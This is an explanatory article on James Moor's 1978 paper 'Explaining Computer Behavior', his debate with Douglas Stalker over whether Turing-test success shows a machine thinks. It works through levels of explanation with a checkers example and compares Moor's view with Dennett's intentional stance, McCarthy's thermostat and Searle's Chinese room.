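# James Moor's "Explaining Computer Behavior" (1978): levels of explanation and the attribution of thought to machines

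## What argument was Moor's paper answering?

"Explaining Computer Behavior" is a three-page paper by the American philosopher James Moor, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 1978 as a reply to another philosopher, Douglas Stalker. In "An Analysis of the Turing Test" (1976), published in the same journal, Moor had argued that a computer able to pass for a person in typed conversation would give us good evidence that it thinks. Stalker answered that the computer's machinery and program would explain its conversation better than thinking would. Moor's main claim in reply is that the two explanations need not compete.

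Moor (1942–2024) spent most of his career at Dartmouth College, and his best-known work is in computer ethics. He wrote his doctoral thesis, "Computer Consciousness" (1972), under Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science whose main subject was explanation.

### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing described his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing. In the usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets out, an interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden respondents, a person and a machine, and must say which is which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help. Typing hides the respondents' looks and voices, and the questions can be about anything. Turing first introduced the game with a man posing as a woman, then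 replaced the man with a machine. Most later writers ignore that detail, according to Saygin, Cicekli and Akman in *Turing Test* (2000), a survey of the first fifty years of debate. Moor defended the simpler version in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001).

Turing did not specify how to score his test. He predicted that in about fifty years a five-minute conversation would let an average interrogator tell machine from person at most 70 percent of the time, and people often mistake this forecast for a pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing fixed neither the length of the game nor the number of rounds. Under a stricter standard, the machine passes only if interrogators do no better than blind guessing. Shieber (2004) uses this standard in his *Introduction* to an anthology that reprints the exchange, and explains that the test needs repeating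 because a guesser gets any single round right half the time.

Whether a program passes depends on the pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent of its judges, and some people announced that it had passed. The other 67 percent were right, which is just inside Turing's forecast but well above chance. An older program, PC Therapist, fooled half of its judges in 1991, which looks like a pass even on the stricter standard. But both trials were very small, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If ten interrogators guess blindly, seven or more of them will be right about one time in six, so a panel of ten can hardly distinguish a machine that judges identify correctly 50 percent of the time from one they identify correctly 70 percent of the time. With a hundred guessers, seventy or more will be right less than once in ten thousand tries.

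All of this was hypothetical in the 1970s. A year after his reply to Stalker, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), Moor called it a "brute fact" that computers had nowhere near the general intelligence of an average human being. His question was what we could reasonably conclude if a machine did pass.

### Moor's argument of 1976

Many readers took the test to be an operational definition of thinking, one that identifies a thing with the procedure for detecting it. On that reading, a machine that passes thinks, and there is nothing more to find out about whether it does. A single convincing hypothetical example of an unthinking machine that passes would then refute the proposal.

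Moor treated the test as a source of inductive evidence instead of a definition of thinking. On his interpretation, a pass is evidence that a computer thinks, much as a rash is evidence of measles. A doctor may be justified in diagnosing measles from a rash, and may withdraw the diagnosis after a blood test. The doctor also knows that the rash isn't the disease itself and that someone without a rash may still be ill. Saygin and colleagues explain that Moor similarly thought a pass could justify the conclusion that a computer thinks, that later evidence could overturn this conclusion, and that a computer which never took the test might show its ability to think in some other way.

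Commentators disagree about whether Moor considers passing the Turing test "sufficient". Saygin and colleagues say that for Moor it is a sufficient condition for granting a computer intelligence, though not an absolute one. Rapaport, in *The Turing Test* (2005), a review of Shieber's anthology, says that for Moor it is neither a definition nor a sufficient condition. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "sufficient", since a pass is enough to justify the belief that a computer thinks but doesn't guarantee that the belief is true.

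Turing might not have objected to dropping the definition. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he declined to define thinking and said that if pressed he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that Turing would not have accepted Moor's alternative, because he never meant the game as an indirect way of finding out what goes on inside a machine. Even if Proudfoot is right about Turing, Moor's claim about what a pass would justify could still be correct.

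In 1964, Keith Gunderson questioned why conversation should be such good evidence of thought when thinking things do so much else. He compared the Turing test to a salesman's demonstration of an "all-purpose" vacuum cleaner that shows it only sucking up dust. Moor replied, in a passage quoted by Saygin and colleagues, that the test allows "direct or indirect testing of virtually all of the activities" we would count as evidence for thinking. An interrogator can test arithmetic or poetry directly by asking for a sum or a sonnet. Cooking is harder to examine by teletype, but the interrogator can still ask how to rescue a curdled sauce.

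Moor's other reason is that the test is severe. The interrogator knows that one of the respondents is a machine and will look for its weak points, so skill at a single task, however complicated, won't be enough. Moor allowed that facts about the machine's insides, or about its behavior outside the test, might later change the verdict, but he denied that we need such facts before reaching one.

The test's breadth and severity show that it gathers a lot of behavior under demanding conditions, but not why behavior should be evidence of *thought*. To explain that, Moor turned to how we attribute thought to each other. Nobody observes another person's thinking. Turing had remarked that we usually get by on a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and had suggested that it would be unfair to demand more of machines. Moor replaced the convention with a reason. Another person's ability to think,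 he wrote in a passage that Proudfoot quotes, is "part of a theory I have to explain his actions". According to this theory, certain processes inside the person handle information, and we accept the theory because it explains what the person does. Moor saw no reason why we could not come to know in the same way that a computer thinks.

This is a parity argument, which applies the same standard to people and computers. If a certain range of behavior justifies the theory when a person produces it, then anyone who rejects the theory for a computer with the same range of behavior needs to explain why. Moor made a similar argument about decisions in 1979, observing that we often judge other people to be competent decision makers knowing only what their performance reveals about their internal operation.

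Moor's argument treats thought as something we posit because it explains behavior. The drawback is that we would lose the reason for positing thought if something else explained the behavior better.

### Stalker's reply

Stalker attacked at exactly this point. His paper, "Why Machines Can't Think", is only four pages long, and Philosophie.ch's *Douglas F. Stalker*, a bibliography, places it at pages 317–320 of the volume in which Moor's answer appears at 325–327. (Stalker kept up an interest in inductive reasoning: he later edited *Grue!*, a collection about a famous puzzle over which patterns we may project into the future.)

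Stalker began by renaming Moor's argument, which, Saygin and colleagues report, he preferred to call explanatory rather than inductive. Rapaport supplies the usual name for what Stalker meant, inference to the best explanation, which is accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the available alternatives do. Ordinary induction extends a pattern, as when we conclude that the next copper wire will conduct electricity because every one so far has. Moor can't be doing that with computers, since nobody has examined a series of computers that passed the test and found thought in each of them. He has a piece of behavior and a theory that would account for it. Stalker's label is therefore fair, and it fits Moor's own talk of a theory that explains people's actions.

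The new label adds the requirement that a hypothesis explain the evidence better than its competitors do. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed, which came to be called Vulcan, did not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Vulcan would have explained the observations had it existed, but a better explanation took away the reason to believe in it. Stalker complained that Moor had shown at most that thinking *would* explain a computer's success, not that it was the best explanation.

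Stalker then offered a competing, mechanical explanation, which refers to the computer's physical structure, its program and its physical surroundings, but not to any mental states. Suppose the interrogator types a question about a poem. The keystrokes reach the machine as electrical signals. The program and the machine's current state determine what it does with those signals, and the circuits carry out each operation until a string of characters goes back down the line. Saying that the computer understood the question or decided on a reply would be a mental explanation, one that refers to thinking, beliefs, goals or decisions.

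According to Saygin and colleagues, Stalker held that this mechanical explanation was preferable to Moor's. It is appealing partly because it is more specific. "It understood the question and wanted to sound modest" might lead us to expect a modest answer of some sort, but the program, together with the machine's state and its input, determines which characters will appear and in what order. The mechanical explanation also seems to leave nothing that we need thinking to explain. Smith (2005), in *The Turing Test*, another review of the anthology, sums up the objection by saying that Moor applies a human theory of mind where "an engineering theory of computers" looks more appropriate.

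Richard Purtill had said something close to this in 1971. He thought the imitation game was really a contest between the questioner and the programmer, because a program written by humans explains everything the computer puts out. He also considered the objection that human minds might be complicated mechanical processes too. If so, he said, we should conclude that people don't think, not that computers do. Geoffrey Sampson objected that thinking is by definition something human beings do. Saygin and colleagues, who recount the dispute, call Purtill's claim bold and note that he did not try to justify it.

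Stalker distinguished people from computers more carefully. According to Saygin and colleagues, he accepted that theories involving thinking can apply to people, but held that computers differ from people in fundamental ways, so such theories may not be the best explanations of what a computer does. One difference that would support his argument is that a computer comes with its program, whereas nobody can write down the instructions a person runs and derive their next remark from them. For people, then, we have no mechanical explanation of the same quality as the mental one. On this reading, Stalker can accept much of the parity argument. He looks for the best available explanation in both cases, but gets different results because different explanations are available.

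Any verdict reached by an inference to the best explanation depends on which explanations we have at the time, so later theories could reverse this one. A future science might explain human behavior so well without mental terms that we would no longer have this reason for crediting people with thought. Or a theory that used mental terms might turn out to be the best account of some machine. The "can't" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. It suggests a permanent barrier, but the argument supports something more like the claim that, given what we can now explain, a computer's success in the Turing test is no reason to say that it thinks.

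Even that weaker conclusion needs a further assumption, that the two explanations are rivals. A better explanation removes the reason for believing a worse one only if accepting one gives us reason to reject the other. Relativity and Vulcan were rivals because each was supposed to account for the same oddity in Mercury's orbit, and once relativity had done so, there was nothing left for a planet to explain. Stalker treated the program and the thinking as rivals in the same way. Moor could accept the whole mechanical explanation of the computer's behavior and still ask whether it defeats the mental one.

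## How can one computer's behavior have several correct explanations?

People describe the same computer in very different terms depending on what they want to know. An engineer tracing a fault talks about voltages and a programmer talks about instructions, and neither thinks the other is wrong. Moor built his 1978 reply to Stalker on this ordinary fact. As Saygin and colleagues summarize it, the reply lists physics, electronic circuitry, programs and abstract automata among the levels at which we can explain a computer's activity, and holds that these explanations are different but not necessarily rivals. Their summary, the conclusion they quote from the paper's last page, and a note that Moor attached to his 1979 paper on computer decisions support this reconstruction:

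1. We can explain a computer's activity at several levels, including its physics, its circuits, its program and the abstract automaton it embodies.
2. Explanations at different levels need not be rivals.
3. An explanation that refers to thinking can stand beside these as one more level.
4. For a computer that passes the Turing test, this mental explanation may be the simplest and the easiest to understand.
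5. So a mechanical explanation of the computer's success, however complete, does not by itself defeat the mental one.

The numbering is not Moor's. The summary contains no separate argument for including thinking among the levels, the step that is hardest to defend.

Moor wrote that it would be "natural and probably most understandable" to explain such a machine's behavior with a theory of mind. Someone with enough patience could instead explain it by going through "thousands of computer instructions or millions of changes in circuit states". On this view, the only problem with Stalker's explanation is its length.

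### One move in a game of checkers

In the 1979 paper Moor discussed a real program, Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which improved with practice until it beat a human champion. No computer could play checkers by examining every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum, in which each term measured a feature of the arrangement of pieces. By playing many games, sometimes against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried new features from a stockpile.

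Moor thought it natural to say that Samuel's program makes decisions. In a narrow sense, he explained, making a decision is just selecting something, as when a conjuror asks you to pick any card. In a broad sense, it also includes working out the options and weighing them. The program does all of this, so Moor counted it as a decision maker in the broad sense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a program has two legal moves, A and B, and scores positions by two features. Its piece lead, weighted 6, is the number of its own pieces minus its opponent's. Its center lead, weighted 2, is the same difference counted only on the central squares. Looking ahead, the program calculates that A will leave it one piece up overall but one behind in the center, while B will leave the pieces level overall and put it three ahead in the center.

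Score of A = 6 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 4

Score of B = 6 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6

At the level of the program, the computer plays B because it selects the move with the larger total, and 6 is larger than 4. At the level of circuits, the machine holds the totals as 0100 and 0110, which are 4 and 6 in binary. A circuit subtracts the second from the first and produces 1110. The leading 1 marks a negative result and sends the machine to the instructions for playing B. At the level of physics, the ones and zeros are high and low voltages, and each voltage follows from earlier ones by the laws of electricity.

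An abstract automaton is a machine described only by its possible states and the rules for moving between them, without reference to its materials. In those terms, the machine was in a certain state when it received a certain board, and its rules for that combination give B. Finally, the mental explanation is that the computer wanted to win and judged that a strong center was worth more here than an extra piece.

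All five explanations can be true of the same move. Altering the machine shows how they differ. We might move the program to a new chip that represents a 1 by a low voltage, or cut the weight it gives the center from 2 to 1. We could also keep the original weights but have the program choose the lowest score, so it plays to lose.

| Change | Physics and circuits | Program | Mental explanation | Move |
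|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original parts and signals | Takes the larger of 4 and 6 | Wants to win, values the center highly | B |
| New chip | Different parts and signals | Unchanged | Unchanged | B |
| New weight | Same parts, different signals | Takes the larger of 5 and 3 | Wants to win, values the center less | A |
| New goal | Same parts, different signals | Takes the smaller of 4 and 6 | Wants to lose | A |

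The new chip changes the physical explanation but none of the higher-level ones. Rapaport, answering a student's question about Moor in 2010, observed that two processors consist of different particles and yet can "do the same thing" at a more abstract level. But a change at a higher level, such as a new weight or a new goal, always makes some physical difference.

One reason to keep the higher-level explanations even when we have a complete physical one is that the program explanation singles out what the machine's choice depended on. The physical explanation includes everything that produced the voltages, but doesn't pick out which parts mattered to the choice. The machine would still have played B with a different chip, but would have played A with a different weight.

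The new weight and the new goal both lead to A, so a spectator who saw only this move couldn't tell which change we had made. Suppose that in another position, one move leaves the program a piece up and one ahead in the center, while the other leaves both features level. The program with the new weight scores these moves at 7 and 0 and chooses the first, while the program that plays to lose scores them at 8 and 0 and chooses the second. "It values the center less" and "it wants to lose" therefore lead to different predictions, which we can check against the machine's moves.

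### When explanations compete

"It wants to win" and "it wants to lose" are competing explanations, because accepting one gives us a reason to reject the other. The same is true of the claims that the weight of the center is 2 and that it is 1. In both cases, the explanations are at the same level and give different answers to the same question.

Explanations at different levels can conflict too. Suppose a spectator says that the program played B because it foresaw an attack on its left side, and we then discover that this version scores only the board immediately after its own move. The program can't look ahead, so this fact about it refutes the spectator's mental explanation. Moor's claim, as Saygin and colleagues report it, allows for this, because he holds only that the explanations are "not necessarily rivals". Stalker would need to find a conflict of this kind, rather than just point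 out that the computer has a program.

Moor's list of levels doesn't define what a level is. One common idea is that the things at each level are built out of things at the level below. *Marr's Three Levels*, a paper on this kind of hierarchy, describes how we can explain an organism's behavior at the biochemical, cellular or psychological level, and a computer's through its logic gates or its machine language. The idea works well for gates, which are built out of transistors, but less well for the step from program to thought, because a judgment about the center isn't built out of instructions in the same way.

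The notion of a level of abstraction in Floridi and Sanders's *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) fits Moor's list better. They think that our descriptions come in layers but doubt that the world does. They define a level of abstraction as a set of "observables", the features that an observer chooses to record, each with a stated range of values. For example, a taster records a wine's color and acidity, while a buyer records its region, vintage and price. The two records have little in common, but they don't conflict.

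A correct description isn't always useful. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen without reason. Everything the observer records is true, but the game looks almost random. Moor similarly remarked in 1979 that what appears capricious at one level may be perfectly lawlike at another. So even if a computer's behavior can be explained in terms of thinking, we have to see how much order that explanation reveals before we can call it a good one.

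### The program in Stalker's explanation

Stalker's mechanical explanation refers to more than one level, because it mentions both the computer's program and its physical structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Moor argued in another 1978 paper, "Three Myths of Computer Science", that we can study a program symbolically, as encoded instructions, or physically, as something stored in a medium. Every program has some physical form, even if it is only ink on paper. He thought the division between software and hardware reflects the different jobs people do rather than two kinds of thing. Parts of a machine that a programmer would call hardware may be called software by an engineer who builds circuits for a hardwired program.

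This is a problem for Stalker. If he means the program as a physical thing, it is already part of the computer's physical structure, and mentioning it separately adds nothing. If he means the program as a set of instructions, he relies on a symbolic interpretation, which treats the machine's physical states as standing for something. Moor's 1979 note explains that we need such an interpretation even to say that a computer does simple arithmetic. For example, the pattern 1110 is physically a row of voltages, and it represents a number only when we read it as one.

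Stalker accepts that a computer's voltages and its program can both explain the same output, so he can't object to higher-level explanations in general. He needs a specific reason to reject explanations that attribute thought to the computer.

One reason he could give is that engineers designed the machine to carry out instructions, so reading its states as instructions only recovers what they put there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer list of levels, proposed by Giuseppe Primiero in 2016, that runs from physical execution up through machine code, programming language, algorithm and specification to intention. The intention belongs to the people who wanted the program. By the same reasoning, we could explain move B by saying that Samuel wanted a program that wins, without supposing that the machine wants anything. So someone can accept several levels above physics without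 accepting one at which the machine has a mind.

### Why compatible explanations may still be false

An explanation can be compatible with everything we know and still be false. Someone might say that an invisible sprite inside the computer's case approved of move B and let it go ahead. No fact about the voltages or the program contradicts this, but we have no reason to believe it.

The same problem arises with Le Verrier's planet Vulcan. General relativity didn't strictly rule out a small planet close to the sun, but it left nothing for such a planet to explain. Stalker could grant that a program and a mind are compatible and still say that the program leaves nothing for the mind to explain.

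Moor's best answer depends on what thinking is. Vulcan would have been an extra object, in addition to the sun and the known planets, but the checkers program's weighing of its options consists of multiplying features by weights and comparing the totals. A full account of those calculations therefore can't make the weighing unnecessary. If a conversational program's thinking likewise consists of what the program does, Stalker's explanation describes the thinking in other terms and doesn't replace it. If thinking is something more than what the program does, Stalker's objection stands.

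Moor argued that a computer's lack of consciousness wouldn't show that it isn't making decisions. A driver in heavy traffic, he pointed out, can make complicated decisions while thinking about something else, and may not be aware of making them. But someone might hold that real decisions require something else the program lacks, such as caring about the outcome. The fact that a computer's behavior can be explained at several levels doesn't refute that view.

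The checkers case is also unusually easy because we can match each part of Moor's broad sense of "decision" to a part of Samuel's program. To do the same for a machine that converses, we would need to know which of its operations amount to understanding a question about a poem, and Moor doesn't identify any in his reply, as Saygin and colleagues summarize it. We can't rely on programmers' words either. Programmers say that a computer "decides" whether two strings of characters match, but Moor conceded that a critic could dismiss this as technical jargon.

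Moor's 1978 reply therefore works best as a defense of a conclusion he had reached on other grounds. If a machine's behavior in the Turing test is good evidence that it thinks, as he argued in 1976, then the fact that it has a program doesn't cancel that evidence. But the mere possibility of a mental explanation doesn't strengthen the evidence.

### Ease of understanding and accuracy

Moor suggests that a mental explanation might be the simplest, in contrast to one that describes millions of circuit changes. This contrast concerns how quickly an explanation can be stated and how easy it is to follow, which depends partly on the audience. An explanation can also be simple in the sense that it assumes little, which is a reason to think it true. Because we often prefer simpler explanations, Moor's suggestion could be read as supplying the missing support, but his contrast doesn't show that the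 mental explanation assumes less.

An explanation that is easier to understand can leave out detail. The mental explanation "It thought a strong center was worth more than a piece" is a good short account of move B, but we can't work out from it how strong the center had to be. We can work it out from the program. If A scores 4 and B leaves the pieces level, the program will play B when B's center lead is 3 and A when it is 1, and a lead of 2 produces a tie.

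Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, later argued that the easy explanation, which refers to a computer's beliefs and goals, often works because it roughly matches how information moves through the machine. In the checkers program, some stored numbers represent the board, and a rule selects the moves that lead toward winning positions. Moor's own example was a word processor that corrects our spelling because it "believes" we should spell differently, and he added that we needn't suppose it has beliefs in the way we do. An explanation can be roughly right about the flow of information without showing that the system thinks.

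In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli addresses a similar trade-off in research that tries to make AI systems' outputs intelligible. Critics complain that the explanations this research produces are not faithful to the system's inner logic. Zerilli defends explanations that resemble the reasons we give for human actions, provided that they also let us track the system's behavior. He argues that such explanations are in many cases enough for us to assess whether an automated decision is justified. That is a different question from whether the system thinks, but Moor also needs the tracking condition, because an explanation that is easy to understand deserves no credit if the machine doesn't behave as it would lead us to expect.

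The choice of level also affects comparisons between computers and people. Moor wrote that asking whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human is usually not very helpful, because we can almost always answer yes or no depending on how we describe the activity. Samuel's program looks a few moves ahead, as a human player does, but unlike a human player it evaluates positions with a polynomial. Moor concluded that we should ask instead how reliably a method produces good performance. But the freedom to choose a description is awkward for his claim that we should judge people and computers by the same standard, because a defender of machine thought can pick a coarse description that makes the two look alike, and a critic can pick a finer one that makes them look different.

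### The range of possible interpretations

In the same note of 1979, Moor acknowledged that a computer's activity has a "wide range of possible interpretations". The pattern 1110 stands for −2 if its leading 1 marks a negative number, and for 14 if it doesn't. A circuit that computes "and" when a high voltage means "true" computes "or" when a high voltage means "false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Suber went further in 1988 and argued that any definite pattern can be made into an executable program by devising a suitable syntax and semantics. The cracks in a rock would then be a program too. If symbolic interpretations are this easy to find, mental ones might be too, and we would learn almost nothing about a machine by finding that its behavior has one.

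A useful interpretation has to fit what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it has done, and most of these interpretations don't. Someone who invents a code to fit the cracks in a particular rock has no idea what the code implies about a rock with different cracks. Our reading of the checkers program, however, implies that the machine will switch to A if we cut the weight of the center to 1, and it does.

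Some unwelcome interpretations pass even this test. One could claim that Samuel's program wants to lose but mistakenly believes that the highest-scoring positions are the worst. This fits every move the program makes, and every move it would make on any other board, just as well as the claim that it wants to win. The two claims conflict, but watching more games wouldn't help us decide between them. Most of us would reject the first because it attributes to the program a mistake that it never corrects, however often it wins. This assumes that a system's beliefs and goals should make sense given each other and what happens to it, and Moor's list of levels doesn't provide that assumption.

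## How does Moor's view compare with Dennett's intentional stance?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account of belief around the assumption of rationality, which Moor's list leaves out. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational and asking what it should do given its beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. It is one of three stances that together look much like Moor's levels.

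The comparison comes from readers. Rapaport, in his 2010 answer to a student, mentioned the "levels" or "stances" that his class had discussed in connection with Moor and Dennett, though he was talking about Moor's account of computers and programs, not the reply to Stalker. Dennett does not appear in Saygin and colleagues' summary of that reply. His paper came out seven years before it, but the dates alone don't show that Moor drew on it. (Moor did use Dennett's phrase much later, in the title of his 2007 article on robot ethics.)

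### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and you attack its queen with a pawn. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict its answer.

From the physical stance, you predict what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett wrote that tracing the effects of your move through every component would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly take this stance when something has gone wrong, for example when the computer doesn't reply because it isn't plugged in.

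From the design stance, you ask what the machine's parts are for and ignore what they are made of. If you know the program, you can work out the move by following its instructions, provided every part does its job. The parts may be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. A breakdown will make the prediction wrong, and only the physical stance lets you foresee one.

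From the intentional stance, you also assume that the design is optimal. You decide what the computer is trying to achieve and what information it has, then predict that it will make the best move given both. Here, you would predict that it will probably save its queen. You don't need to know the program, but your prediction can fail if the design is flawed. Suppose the program plays the first legal move on its list whenever its clock runs low. You could then foresee the loss of the queen from the code, but not from the assumption that the computer will choose the best move.

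Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent player. The same person could, without inconsistency, take the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

### Levels and the assumption of rationality

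Moor's levels differ in what they describe, while Dennett's stances differ in what the predictor assumes. Moor listed circuits, programs and abstract automata separately, but they mostly fall within Dennett's design stance. Stalker's mechanical explanation combines the physical stance with the design stance, which it uses when it cites the program. Dennett's scheme is coarser than Moor's, but it gives a reason for drawing a line between the program and the mind, which is that we start to assume rationality at that point.

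Dennett (1991) also ranked the stances in *Real Patterns*, writing that physical predictions trump design predictions, which trump intentional ones, but that the more reliable predictions usually require far too much calculation. So Stalker is right on one point, that we should trust the program if it and the mental description lead us to expect different replies.

To predict behavior from beliefs and desires, we have to assume rationality. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We expect it to go for the cheese because we assume it will act sensibly on what it sees and wants. Without that assumption, its beliefs and desires would also be compatible with its walking up to the cat.

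Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, added rules for deciding which beliefs to attribute. We first attribute beliefs in the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. We attribute a false belief only when a special history explains it, such as an illusion or a lie from someone trustworthy. These rules count against the suggestion that Samuel's checkers program is trying to lose but misjudges its positions, because nothing in its history would explain the mistake.

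A rational system can still give wrong answers. Saygin and colleagues recall Turing's idea that a machine taking his test might pause for about 30 seconds over a sum and sometimes get it wrong. The wrong answer would be a lapse if the machine's goal were arithmetic, but it is sensible when the goal is to pass for a person.

Moor could accept all of this, but his 1976 argument doesn't depend on it. He treated thinking as inner information processing, and a muddled thinker still processes information.

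### Prediction and explanation

Moor wanted to explain why a computer passes the test, whereas Dennett was mainly interested in prediction. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The bet is safe, and would be just as safe with Martians if we could talk to them, but winning it wouldn't show how mathematicians multiply. Dennett concluded that the success of an intentional prediction can't confirm or disconfirm any particular picture of a system's design.

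Dennett called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it takes intelligence for granted. A scientist who describes an event in the brain as a message takes out what Dennett called a "loan of intelligence", since a message needs a reader. The scientist must then find a mechanism that does the reading without containing an intelligent reader.

This is a problem for Moor, who argued from behavior to what goes on inside the computer. If Dennett is right, we learn little about how a computer works from being able to treat it successfully as a thinker. Moor might answer that his hypothesis is only that the computer processes information in some way. But Stalker already believes that, because he thinks the computer runs a program. Moor needs a hypothesis specific enough for Stalker to reject, but conversation alone gives less support to a more specific hypothesis.

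Dennett later moved somewhat closer to Moor. In 1981 he argued that if a versatile system can be predicted in this way, there is a "severe constraint on the internal constitution" of that system, because a device can't respond appropriately to many kinds of information in many situations without a complicated inner organization.

### What a physical description leaves out

Stalker could ask what a mind would still explain once we know the whole mechanism. Dennett considered a similar challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything we do particle by particle, without any need to talk about beliefs. The challenge is whether, from the Martians' point of view, we would then have no beliefs.

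Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker ordered 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a real pattern.

In 1991 Dennett argued that a real pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than listing every element, whether or not anyone has thought of it. His example was a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a faulty printer has reversed nine of the dots, we can state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, because 2¹⁰ is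 1,024, so the list takes 90 bits and the whole description is still much shorter than 900. If the printer had reversed half the dots at random, the list would take 4,500 bits, and the rule would save nothing.

He then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell stays as it is at the next tick if exactly two of its eight neighbors are on, will be on if exactly three are, and will be off otherwise. That rule is the entire physics of the grid, yet the grid can contain a working computer that plays chess. Someone who recognizes the chess player can predict what happens next by working out a good move. Otherwise, making the same prediction requires calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

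Moor made the mental explanation sound like a convenience for people who don't have the patience to work through a computer's instructions or circuits. On Dennett's view, even someone with unlimited patience would miss a regularity if they described only the cells.

But Stalker's explanation includes the program, which is already a very compact description of those trillions of cells. The argument from patterns therefore works better against a purely physical explanation than against his. To show that the mental description adds something to the program, Dennett would have to point to a wider pattern, such as many chess programs with quite different instructions all rescuing a threatened queen.

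### Does success make the description true?

Dennett's answer became bolder over time. In 1971 he thought doubts about whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs were misplaced. He had claimed only that predictions based on attributing beliefs to it work, and we make the same predictions if we talk about its stored information instead. He added that deciding whether a machine is an intentional system, meaning one we can predict by attributing beliefs to it, is much easier than deciding whether it can really think.

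By 1981 Dennett held that any system whose behavior the intentional stance reliably and abundantly predicts is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He excluded trivial successes, such as predicting that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we invented the beliefs to fit.

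On Moor's inductive interpretation, we might change our minds about whether a machine thinks after finding that it had passed the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. Dennett's 1981 account leaves less room for such a discovery to change our minds, because it holds that having beliefs is just being predictable in the right way. This brings Dennett closer to the operational definition that Moor rejected, although his criterion covers a system's behavior in general and not just one test.

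Dennett also accepted that there may be no single right answer about what someone believes. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two observers interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs but sometimes predict different actions, and over time their predictions are about equally successful. Dennett thought that both observers could be describing real patterns, and that no deeper fact need settle which beliefs are really hers. Moor thought of thinking as a process inside the person, so he had more reason to expect Ella's inner workings to settle the question.

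Millhouse (2021) says it remains unclear how far *Real Patterns* is committed to realism about beliefs, and proposes a stricter criterion based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program could do the interpreting. The rock whose cracks someone reads as a program would score poorly, because the code for reading the cracks would have to supply almost all of the pattern itself.

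Usefulness alone is too weak a standard for attributing beliefs and desires. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. This was a helpful way to think about protecting a water pump, but hardly anyone would conclude that lightning has desires. Dennett declined to draw a sharp line between systems that really have beliefs and those we merely treat as having them. His argument gives good reason to think the patterns of behavior he describes are real, but someone who thinks belief requires more than a pattern of behavior can accept this and still deny that the patterns amount to belief.

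### The beliefs of a thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to a very simple machine. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about unrelated matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, and needn't understand the concept of being too cold.

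McCarthy conceded that we can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them, and that he was partly being provocative. But he thought such a description legitimate whenever it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful if it also helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve.

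McCarthy also gave reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even if we have its complete code. We may be unable to observe its current state, a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and the beliefs may be easier to understand than the code. The last reason is very close to Moor's. McCarthy acknowledged that all his reasons concern the limits of what we can find out and calculate.

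The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat claim absurd. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), he argued that a program only manipulates symbols by their form, while a belief has a meaning. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them by shape. By following the rules, this person gives written answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the person lacks.

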